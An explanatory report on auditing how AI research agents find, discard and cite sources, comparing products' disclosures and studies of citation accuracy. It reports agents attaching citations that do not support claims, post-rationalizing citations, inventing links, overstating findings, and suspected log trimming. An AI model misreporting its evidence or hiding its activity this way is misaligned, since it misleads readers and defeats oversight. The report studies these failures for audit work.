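# Letting users audit how an AI research agent selected and weighed its sources

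## How does a research agent find, discard and cite sources?

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, runs many web searches, reads some of what it finds and writes a report with citations. Companies usually sell it as "deep research", and OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer a version. It is built around a large language model, which produces text and can also issue commands to other software, such as a search engine or a page reader. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, defines these systems partly by their "adaptive planning, and iterative tool use", which means that what the agent finds at one step changes what it does next. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that the products differ in speed and citation style but increasingly share one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

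In each pass through that cycle, the agent chooses how to word a query and which results to open. At some point it decides that it has enough. Together, these choices are called source selection. The reader of the finished report sees only the resulting links. It is an open question whether agents should also show users which sources they considered, what they left out and how far they trusted each one.

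Suppose someone asks a research agent whether a supplement improves sleep. Of the 20 relevant studies, 12 are favourable and 8 are unfavourable. The agent opens 6 of them (5 favourable, 1 unfavourable) and cites 4, all favourable. In the table, a favourable study scores +1 and an unfavourable one −1.

| Invented example | Favourable | Unfavourable | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant studies | 12 | 8 | +0.20 |
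| Studies the agent opened | 5 | 1 | +0.67 |
| Studies the agent cited | 4 | 0 | +1.00 |

A candidate pool, in *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a fixed set of documents that an agent could have read on a question. Here, it is the 20 studies. The paper compares the average over the pool with the average over the documents the agent read. In the example, the pool leans slightly towards the supplement, the studies the agent read lean heavily towards it, and the studies it cited all favour it. A reader who checks all four citations may find nothing wrong.

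The counts do not prove that the agent did a bad job. The unfavourable studies may have been tiny or badly run, and leaving them out would then have been good judgement, but the reader of the report cannot tell whether the omission was justified.

### Searching, opening and stopping

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the agent's actions to three: search, fetch and stop. A search takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). A fetch returns the text of one page. The agent alternates between the two until it stops, then writes its report from the question and the material it has gathered. Some systems add a tool for finding a phrase within an open page, which lets the agent narrow its focus from the whole collection to a document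 and then to a passage (*OpenResearcher*, 2026).

An agent can't assess a study that none of its searches return, and such misses are common. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents can find the papers that inspire new research, and found that an agent's searches missed about half of the relevant papers. The first search, which used the question as written, found about two-thirds of the relevant papers that the agent saw. Follow-up searches added few, and in the runs that the researchers traced, they narrowed to a subtopic and missed the rest, so a long list of queries is weak evidence of a broad search.

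The wording of a query still makes a large difference. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 questions, each with one research paper as its answer. The right paper appeared in the results for 207 questions when they told the agent to use the whole question as its query, and for 476 with short keyword queries. Accuracy rose much less, from 17.8% to 24.6%, because the agent often didn't look inside the right paper after finding it. With keyword queries, it searched inside the right paper on only 191 questions. On 277, the paper appeared in its results, but the agent never looked inside and answered wrongly.

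A paper's position in the search results seems to affect whether the agent looks inside it. Li and Zhao's agent looked inside 53% of the target papers that first appeared in the top five results, against 21% of those that first appeared below rank 50. They did not vary rank on its own, so harder questions could explain some of that gap. Forcing the agent to look inside some paper after each search made it do so 27% more often, but it reached the right paper on only eight more questions, and its accuracy did not change. Li and Zhao also made sure their collection contained the target papers, so an agent on the open web may well see fewer of the papers it needs.

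Other experiments hold the documents fixed and change only their order. Xiao and colleagues ran two small open models on questions from systematic reviews, listing either the supporting or the opposing studies first. The average score of the studies the agent read moved by 0.24 on the scale from −1 to +1. In their explanation, finding a supporting study early prompts similar queries, so the agent opens more supporting results and stops before it meets the counterevidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results, with models appearing more sensitive to the order of evidence when they search for themselves than when they receive every document in full at the start.

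Research agents often cite pages they have not opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) counted page openings behind 65 reports from each of several systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fetched 2%, but this may understate how much it read, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form and outsiders cannot see how much of each page the model received without a fetch. An open-source agent called QUEST visited 74% of its cited pages but never received their raw text. Instead, a separate model read each page and passed back an extract chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal, so "opened" can mean different things in different systems. Pages also fail to load. In one set of 100 tasks, Yu and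 colleagues found that websites' defences against automated visitors had blocked 392 of 4,666 steps.

An agent may stop searching because it decides to or because it reaches a limit. Yu and colleagues, who used a model to classify the failures, found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 75 of 100 tasks in one test set, while MiroThinker-30B did so on one. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool describes a default cap on the search text returned during a run, which developers can lift for research that "might otherwise stop" at the limit. In Li and Zhao's study, 167 of the 277 failures with an uninspected paper ended at a limit on text or turns. The agent in the sleep example may have stopped at six studies because it judged the question settled or because it reached a limit, and the report could read the same in both cases.

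### Writing and citing

An agent may read a page and still leave it out of the report. Yu and colleagues describe agents that overlook useful evidence they already have, and others that fail to reconcile conflicting sources and rely on whichever appeared early or prominently. They found this second failure in 10 of 100 runs of one research framework and 23 of 100 runs of another.

Agents probably discard most evidence, meaning material they saw or read but did not use, for ordinary reasons such as repetition or irrelevance. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 documents per query and cited a median of six. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) defines document utilization as the number of documents cited divided by the number retrieved. This ratio shows how much an agent discarded but not why, so an agent that drops six duplicates can have the same utilization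 as one that drops six inconvenient trials.

The last step is to attach the citations, which agents do in different ways. Some models write each citation along with its sentence, while others finish the text and then find sources for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that in the design Anthropic published in 2025, a lead agent sends subagents to search in parallel. After the research loop ends, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report and decides where the citations belong, according to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*.

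In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) regard citations added after the answer is written as unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model produced it. That seems a little too strong for a system like Anthropic's, where the lead agent writes from its subagents' findings and a cited page may well have shaped the sentence that cites it, although the citation is not evidence that it did.

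Citation correctness is whether the cited page supports the claim attached to it. A reader can check this by comparing the claim with the page.

A citation is faithful if the cited page influenced the model when it produced the claim. Readers cannot tell this from the finished text, because the model could have written the same sentence with the same link even if the page had not influenced it.

Wallat and colleagues use the capital of Germany to illustrate the difference between correct and faithful citations. A model can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the page did not influence the answer. They call this post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Wallat and colleagues' formal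 definition also requires a faithful citation to be correct. Keeping faithfulness and correctness separate is more convenient for an audit, since a page can influence a sentence that misreports it.

The finished report shows almost none of the sources lost during the research unless the agent mentions them. A complete activity log, the machine record of the searches an agent ran and the pages it opened, would show more of them, but not all.

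| How the source drops out | What the report reveals | What a complete activity log reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No query brings it up | Nothing | Nothing, without a candidate pool for comparison |
| The agent sees it in the results and passes over it | Nothing | A listing with no opening |
| The page does not load | Usually nothing | A failed fetch |
| The run ends too soon | Usually nothing | The last action, perhaps the limit that ended the run |
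| The agent reads it and leaves it out | Nothing | An opening with no matching citation, and no reason |
| The agent relies on it without citing it | Nothing | An opening, but no sign of the reliance |

### What an agent could disclose

Auditing a research agent's report means checking how the agent selected and weighed its sources, using records and the sources themselves, without redoing the research. Similarly, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) say in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that independent reviewers should be able to verify individual claims with far less effort than the agent spent producing them. Checking source selection requires more, because it includes material that no claim in the report cites. The tools for it are immature. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

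An agent could disclose a log of what it did, links between its claims and passages in its sources, and its explanation of why it trusted a source. Each can be wrong in a different way and needs its own test, which is easy to miss when all three are called "transparency".

In the sleep example, an activity log would list the queries and the six page openings, including the unfavourable study that never reached the report. Testing whether the log is complete and accurate requires an independent record of the traffic between the agent and the web. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, suspected that OpenAI was trimming its logs in early 2025, because 7% of the citations from its GPT-4o search models pointed to pages that did not appear in the logs. A log can also be misread. For the OpenAI models that Singha Roy and colleagues studied, counting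 only the logged "open" actions would have missed about three-quarters of the page openings, because those pages came back inside the results of other calls.

When a claim is linked to a passage, anyone with access to the page can read the passage and judge whether it supports the claim, without knowing how the agent works. Rasheed and colleagues argue for links of this kind because a log records what an agent did but not which evidence supports which conclusion. They would also have the links mark passages that contradict a claim. Without such marks, the four links to favourable studies in the sleep example could all be sound and pass every check, yet still give the reader a one-sided view of the research.

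The model's own account is harder to test. Suppose the agent writes that it trusted one sleep study because it was large and randomized. A reader can confirm that the study was large and randomized, but this does not show that either fact affected the agent's answer. To find out, a tester has to change something and rerun the agent, for instance by presenting the same results with a much smaller sample. If the agent treats the study the same way, sample size was probably not the reason. Wallat and colleagues propose tests of this sort for citations, in which altering the relevant information in a cited document should change either the statement or how the model arrives at it, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation. Because a model may make different choices each time, the tester needs many runs. The tester also needs enough access to the agent to control what it reads.

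## What do current research agents show their users?

The big commercial research agents link their claims to sources, and some also show a running account of the research. The help pages and developer guides compared here, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, do not describe any list of pages the agent read but rejected, with reasons, or any rating of each source's reliability.

OpenAI documents the most. According to its *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the research plan before the work starts, follow its progress and interrupt to change the focus or the permitted sources. The finished report includes a "sources used" section and an activity history. OpenAI does not specify how detailed that history is, but TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* gives an example. When the outlet asked for data on people aged 35 to 50, the agent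 noted in its log that its sources used different age bands and that it would use the closest ones, such as 35–54 for data from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. A reader would want to know that, since it could change the numbers. But the agent has no fixed place to record such decisions, so it may have made some even when the log mentions none.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models get a more systematic record through its API, the interface that lets other software use the models. OpenAI's guide *Web search* describes a log of each search, each page opened and each search within a page, usually including the queries. Developers can also request a "sources" field, which is meant to list every web address the model consulted and is often longer than the list of citations. In the sleep example, the field would include the unfavourable study, but not why the agent left it out. The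 guide also describes the field as listing all addresses "retrieved during a web search", so the model may not have read every page listed.

Whether users see any of this depends on the developer. OpenAI requires apps to display citations as prominent, clickable links. *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for its older research models, only suggests showing users the rest of the log, as one of several precautions against leaking private data. ChatGPT's business customers can also get details of deep research activity through a compliance interface.

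Google puts more emphasis on showing the agent's reasoning. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a panel where users can follow what the model has learned so far and what it plans to do next. In the business version, the agent streams questions and answers as it works, according to Google's *Get reports with Deep Research*. Google also says Gemini critically evaluates information and identifies inconsistencies when it writes the report, but does not mention a place where users can inspect those evaluations.

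*Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro*, by the outside research firm Cottrill Research, found that a 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research displayed its key search terms and how it gathered its resources. One exported report ended with a list of 74 cited sources that gave the date Gemini accessed each page but not the publication date, which makes it harder to spot an outdated source.

The Sources button in Google's Gemini apps opens a side panel of links, which may include content that is only "related to parts of Gemini's response", according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. A reader who treats every link in the panel as evidence for the answer could therefore be wrong about some of them.

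Anthropic and Mistral document little beyond citations. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* promises "easy-to-check citations" and does not mention a search log. Mistral's *Do I get access to Deep Research sources?* calls transparency a key part of the product, but the transparency it describes consists of buttons in the report that open the full reference for a source. These features help readers check the sources a report cites but not find what it omits.

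| | ChatGPT deep research | OpenAI's API | Gemini Deep Research | Claude Research | Mistral Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Activity history, detail unspecified | Usually | Key terms shown in 2025 | – | – |
| Pages opened | Activity history, detail unspecified | Yes | Shown in some form in 2025 | – | – |
| Pages consulted but not cited | – | Yes, on request | – | – | – |
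| Reasons for rejecting a page | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reliability judgments | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reasoning | Notes in activity history | Summary, on request | Thinking panel | Summary at most | – |
| Export | Markdown, Word, PDF | Structured data | Google Docs, copied text | – | – |

A dash means the documentation does not mention the item. The product may still have it, since companies often change an interface before they update the help page. The table omits Perplexity because the evidence on it comes from 2025 API logs, discussed below.

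An exported report may contain less than the on-screen version. OpenAI lists the activity history as part of the report view but does not say whether the downloaded file includes it. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes exporting the report to Google Docs and copying its text, but not exporting the thinking panel. A colleague who receives the sleep report as a document may therefore get the text and links without a record of the search. The original may also be unavailable later, because deleting a ChatGPT conversation deletes its research, and Gemini users can find past reports only if they have left activity saving on.

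### Reasoning summaries

An agent's reason for rejecting a study, if it had one, would most likely appear in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Users often see only a summary of this text. OpenAI's API, for example, does not return its models' raw reasoning. Developers can opt in to a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization.

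Anthropic's rules are similar. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the visible reasoning text is always a summary written by a different model. On recent Claude models, developers receive no summary unless they ask for one. The full reasoning is returned only in encrypted form, which developers cannot read but the model can use to continue from where it stopped. Several models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says the summaries are meant to prevent misuse. These rules are for developers, and the Claude app may display reasoning differently. Anthropic says that turning on Research in the app also turns on extended thinking by default.

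Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking. Such summaries may still not help much with an audit, because the reason for dropping one page out of dozens may not count as a key idea. If the summary of the sleep research doesn't mention the unfavourable study, the model may never have written down a reason for dropping it, or the summarizing model may have cut that reason. In OpenAI's own example of a summary, the question is the capital of France, and most of the summary is about keeping the answer brief and clear. Even a full trace may not reveal what influenced the answer.

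### Pages visited and pages cited

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure how many of the pages that models visit go uncited. They used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers came from 11 search-enabled versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar, and were ordinary search answers rather than long research reports.

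The attribution gap for an answer is the number of different relevant pages in the model's search log minus the number of different pages cited in the text. Every logged page counts as relevant without a separate check, because the provider is assumed to have already removed the irrelevant ones. Citations that do not match a page in the log are excluded.

| Model family | Median pages logged | Median pages cited | Median gap | Predicted gap for a standard query |
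|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.04 |
| Sonar | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.12 |

The paper's main estimate, that Gemini and Sonar each leave about three relevant sites uncited per query, comes from the last column. A statistical model estimates the probability that an answer has a gap and the size of the gap when there is one, then multiplies the two to get the expected gap. For Gemini, the probability was 70.3%, which implies an average of about 4.3 uncited pages in the answers that had a gap. For Sonar, it was 99.3%, with an average of about 3.1.

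Strauss and colleagues made these predictions for a current-affairs question with five search results and an answer of about 2,100 characters. Sonar typically logged ten pages, so the prediction of three is probably too low for an ordinary Sonar answer, and the median of five is a better guide.

Strauss and colleagues found no citations in 92% of Gemini's answers, but they counted only references within the text. A product that shows users its links in a side panel, as the Gemini app does, could therefore score zero. Gemini's logs recorded no search for 34% of answers, and those answers had a gap of zero even though the user received no sources.

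GPT-4o seems to do best, with a gap close to zero, but a provider can shrink its gap either by citing more pages or by logging fewer. Strauss and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's small gap to suspected log trimming, which would have left mostly the cited pages. The model could have produced some of the citations missing from the logs from memory. But when Strauss and colleagues ran a few searches in OpenAI's own interface, they saw far more website visits than in the API logs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test was small and the two products may search differently. Still, a company can score better on this measure by hiding pages, so Sonar's gap of five may look worse than GPT-4o's near-zero gap simply because Perplexity disclosed more.

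Strauss and colleagues also compared how models handled the same question. When a model logged more pages than its rival, each extra page came with between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. This rate varied more between versions of one company's models than between companies. It was about 0.19 for one version of Sonar, for example, and 0.44 for another. This supports their view that the gap between pages logged and pages cited depends heavily on how a company designs its search system. They regard uncited pages as a form of exploitation because publishers get no credit for them, but for someone auditing a report, an uncited page is a problem only if it would have changed the conclusion.

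These numbers are now old. OpenAI scheduled the GPT-4o search models for shutdown in July 2026, and it now says its "sources" field gives the complete list, which the 2025 logs seemed to lack. The newer agent in *CITECHOICE* typically cited about half of what it retrieved, much as Sonar did, though the two studies used different systems and questions.

### A more detailed display

Some users want to see more of the process. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight frequent users of research agents to run a task in their preferred product and think aloud about when they would want to step in. They concluded that most commercial products show the research process in a "simplified and incomplete" form. One participant could see that OpenAI's agent was searching for a topic or reading a webpage, but not what it was looking for or finding there. Three found it hard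 to tell how far the research had got. Another often wanted to trace a conclusion to its evidence but found this "very cumbersome", because it meant finding the right source and then the right passage within it.

Participants also complained that they could not correct an agent once it had gone off course. That complaint is now partly out of date, at least for ChatGPT, which lets users interrupt.

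Pan and colleagues then built an interface, also called InterDeepResearch, with three linked views:

- A chat-style view lists the agent's actions in order, with short explanations before and after each one.
- A graph shows each action as a box. Dashed lines give the order of the actions, and solid lines connect an action to the earlier ones whose information it used.
- A set of cards holds the information itself, including search results, the text of webpages and the agent's notes.

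The graph could expose some discarded evidence. In the sleep example, the unfavourable study would probably appear as a box with no solid line to the agent's conclusions. A reader could open its card and judge whether the agent should have used it. The interface doesn't include a reliability rating or require the agent to say why it left a page out, so the reader would have to make that judgement alone.

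Users can also select a piece of text and click "Trace". A separate AI agent then searches the material that fed into that text for supporting evidence, and repeats the search on whatever it finds until it reaches the original sources. This would save the participant quoted above a lot of work. But the agent looks for support after the text is written, so it does not test whether a citation is faithful.

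Fifteen frequent users tried the system after a guided tour and rated it on a five-point scale. They gave it 4.80 for making the research process transparent and 4.33 for tracing, although three complained about the wait. The graph scored 4.60. The chat-style list, probably the closest of the three to a commercial activity history, scored 4.20. Participants disagreed about it, and four used it sparingly. One participant traced an interesting job listing to a niche forum about studying abroad and found more useful listings there.

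The ratings are weak evidence that the interface improves audits. The study had no control group, and participants compared the system with their memories of other products. Pan and colleagues did not measure whether participants caught more errors. One participant felt "quite confident" that the final report was truthful because they had come to trust the agent while working with it, but that trust would be misplaced if the report was wrong. Two others wanted more help simplifying the information as research steps accumulated, so a full record can be hard to manage even for people who use these agents often.

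## Do cited pages support the claims attached to them?

Cited pages often do not support the claims attached to them. In one 2026 test of leading commercial models, almost every link worked and most led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. These figures depend heavily on how researchers measure support. For example, Google's AI-written search summaries score about 95% on health claims in one study and about 50% in another.

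*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports that about a quarter of the citations from four AI search engines did not support the sentences they were attached to. In a 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of questions about where a news excerpt came from. Both tests covered systems that are now out of date.

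### How researchers measure support

To measure citation correctness, researchers split a report into claims, fetch the page behind each citation and judge whether the page supports the claim. Reports contain too many citations for people to check them all, so the judge is usually another language model, and people check a sample of its verdicts.

Suppose the sleep report contains the sentence "In a trial of 120 adults, four weeks of the supplement cut the time to fall asleep by 12 minutes." The cited page confirms the 120 adults and the four weeks, but the cut was 8 minutes. The score depends on the rule:

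| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Split the sentence into three facts and score each one | 2 of 3 |
| Fail the sentence if any part lacks support | 0 of 1 |
| Pass the citation if the page supports some key points | 1 of 1 |

Researchers handle partly supported sentences in three ways. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) splits answers into single facts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fails a whole sentence if any part of it fails. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, instructs its judge to accept a partial match.

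Claims without a citation also matter. If a report makes ten factual claims and cites sources for six, and those sources support five of the six, it scores 83% on its cited claims but only 50% on all its claims. The stricter measure, usually called citation recall, counts a missing citation as a failure.

Some pages cannot be checked because they are behind a paywall, block automated visitors or have disappeared. Leaving them out assumes that they support their claims about as often as the other pages do, while counting them as failures penalizes an agent for citing a good page behind a paywall. Pages also change. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims about climate and weather, mostly because the forecasts on the cited pages had changed before the researchers fetched them.

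The judge also makes mistakes, which can change the score substantially. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used a model called HallOumi to check health answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. In a sample of 100 statements, however, human checkers accepted 67 and HallOumi only 54. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those cases HallOumi rejected a statement the humans had accepted.

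HallOumi therefore accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9.1%). If *s* is the true share of supported statements, then:

0.471 = 0.761 × *s* + 0.091 × (1 − *s*)

This gives *s* = 0.567, matching the corrected figure of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction is based on 100 statements.

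Human checkers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, so the specialists probably missed many of them. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI models. This task was harder than comparing a claim with one page, because the specialists had to consider the wider literature.

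### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model ran in an agent that could search the web and was told to cite its sources. A program then paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the pages. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A sentence failed the last check if the page contradicted it or did not mention the facts, or if the judge was unsure.

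| Model (six of the 14) | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 24% to 77%. So a reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic has learned little about whether the claims are correct. GPT-5.4's citations would nearly always pass this check, although fewer than half supported their claims.

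There are reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. Onweller and colleagues report a total of 130 questions, but the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model. They also tested the models in their own agent, so the scores may not apply to the companies' research products. Their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have matched some sentences with sources that were not cited for them.

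### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. They tested seven limits between 2 and 150. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims at five of those limits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
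| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of claims supported by their cited pages fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. These drops average 42 points, so the "approximately 42%" drop in the paper's abstract means percentage points. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout.

Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to keep track of. That is plausible, but part of the drop could come from the scoring method, which compares each sentence with one cited page at a time. If an agent combines three studies in a sentence and cites all three, each page may support only a third of the sentence, and all three citations can fail even though the sentence is accurate. Agents that search more probably write more sentences like this. The starting scores may also be unreliable,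 since an agent with two tool calls can't cite many pages.

GPT-5.4's decline was also uneven, with most of it occurring from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150 calls. Claude's decline was steadier and is perhaps better evidence of a real effect, but two models are too few to establish a general rule.

Singha Roy and colleagues used a different measure, scoring how far a report's main conclusions went beyond the evidence in its cited documents. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within a single system, reports with more citations were no worse than reports with fewer (the correlation was 0.03). The difference between systems may therefore come from how they read and write rather than how much they cite.

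### Claims that are too strong

Overstatement is easy to miss because the cited page supports part of the claim. In the sleep example, the trial might have found a benefit in older adults with insomnia, while the report concludes that the supplement "improves sleep".

Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the report's cited documents for support, and another looks for limits and counterevidence. A judge then rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On questions about AI research, the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

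These ratings are fairly subjective. One of the two human annotators agreed with only 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or higher, so the true shares could be a good deal lower. The gap between Gemini and the GPT-5.6 models is large enough that it is probably real.

Singha Roy and colleagues also reduced smoothing by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents their reports had cited, along with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions rated 3 or higher fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either one alone, the documents or the instructions, helped much less. An agent that has read only a short extract may not have seen the caveats it should include.

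### Links to pages that never existed

The most basic failure is a citation to an invented web address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to separate invented links from dead ones. They requested each address and, if it failed, searched for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as dead if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

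Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research did worst, with 18.5% failing and 13.3% apparently invented. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% failed and 3.5% appeared to be invented, so most of its bad links led to real pages that had since gone offline. These systems date from 2025 or earlier.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds. That seems doubtful, because the archive has not saved every page, and a real page that disappeared without a saved copy would count as invented. This problem does not affect the rate of failed links.

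Invented links are also relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites blocked it, but most of those sampled opened in a real browser. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool tests only whether a page exists, so it would not catch the unsupported claims that Onweller and colleagues found attached to working links.

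### Eight measures of a cited answer

A single score can hide whether an agent cites the wrong source or has no good source to cite. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues separate these problems in *DeepTRACE* with eight measures based on user complaints in an earlier study. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to public AI search engines and research agents and collected the answers.

Each answer gets two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites. The second marks which sources support the statement, whether or not it cites them. In the worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The second grid marks ten cases where a source supports a statement. The answer cites the source in only four of them, so its citation thoroughness is 40%.

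| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions that give only one side | 54.7% | 80.1% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers with the highest confidence rating | 15.2% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 87.5% | 12.4% | 22.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites | 0.0% | 14.5% | 57.5% |
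| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 53.6% | 97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to cover every supported statement | 87.5% | 33.1% | 5.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1% | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| Citation thoroughness | Supporting links that the text cites | 87.5% | 27.1% | 9.1% |

The columns show each company's deep research mode. The research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 39% to 79%. GPT-5 did best on most measures, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided.

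The table may contain errors. For GPT-5 and two other systems, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The unsupported share is a percentage of the relevant statements only, so there is no reason for the two to add up to 100%. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of pages that their tool could not read, and their AI judge agreed only moderately with human checkers (a correlation of 0.62). The paper's measures are more useful than its exact results, especially the distinction between accuracy and thoroughness.

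### Where the errors begin

When a research agent uses subagents, a claim can pass through several rewrites before it reaches the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences back through three open-source systems. They compared each sentence with the material that the lead agent had received. If that material supported the sentence and the citations matched, they repeated the test on the subagent that had supplied the material. They continued until they found the agent that introduced the error or reached the original page.

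They sorted the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the agent's input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports the sentence but had no citation of its own.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, and the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the citations the sentence needs but not all.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the lead agent | Errors that were hallucinations |
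|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

A low score can mean different things. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the faulty sentences had support somewhere in the agent's material, but the citation was missing or incomplete. MS-Agent sometimes cited a subagent's internal notes, which readers cannot open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a smaller model, often attached a made-up statistic to a real source. That error is much more likely to mislead readers.

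Problems were far more common when text combined several documents than when it was copied from one. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages had a problem, compared with 70.8% of the sentences sampled from the subagent that turned search results into research notes. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced those notes with the extracts, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information helped about as much. Each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could account for some of the gain.

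The tracing is also imperfect. Hirsch and colleagues used 20 questions, and their AI judge's label matched the human annotators' label for 76% of the sentences they compared. But they read the pages from the systems' own logs instead of fetching them again, which avoids errors from changed or blocked pages. An outside auditor could do the same with a commercial agent only if the company shared the page text and the messages between subagents.

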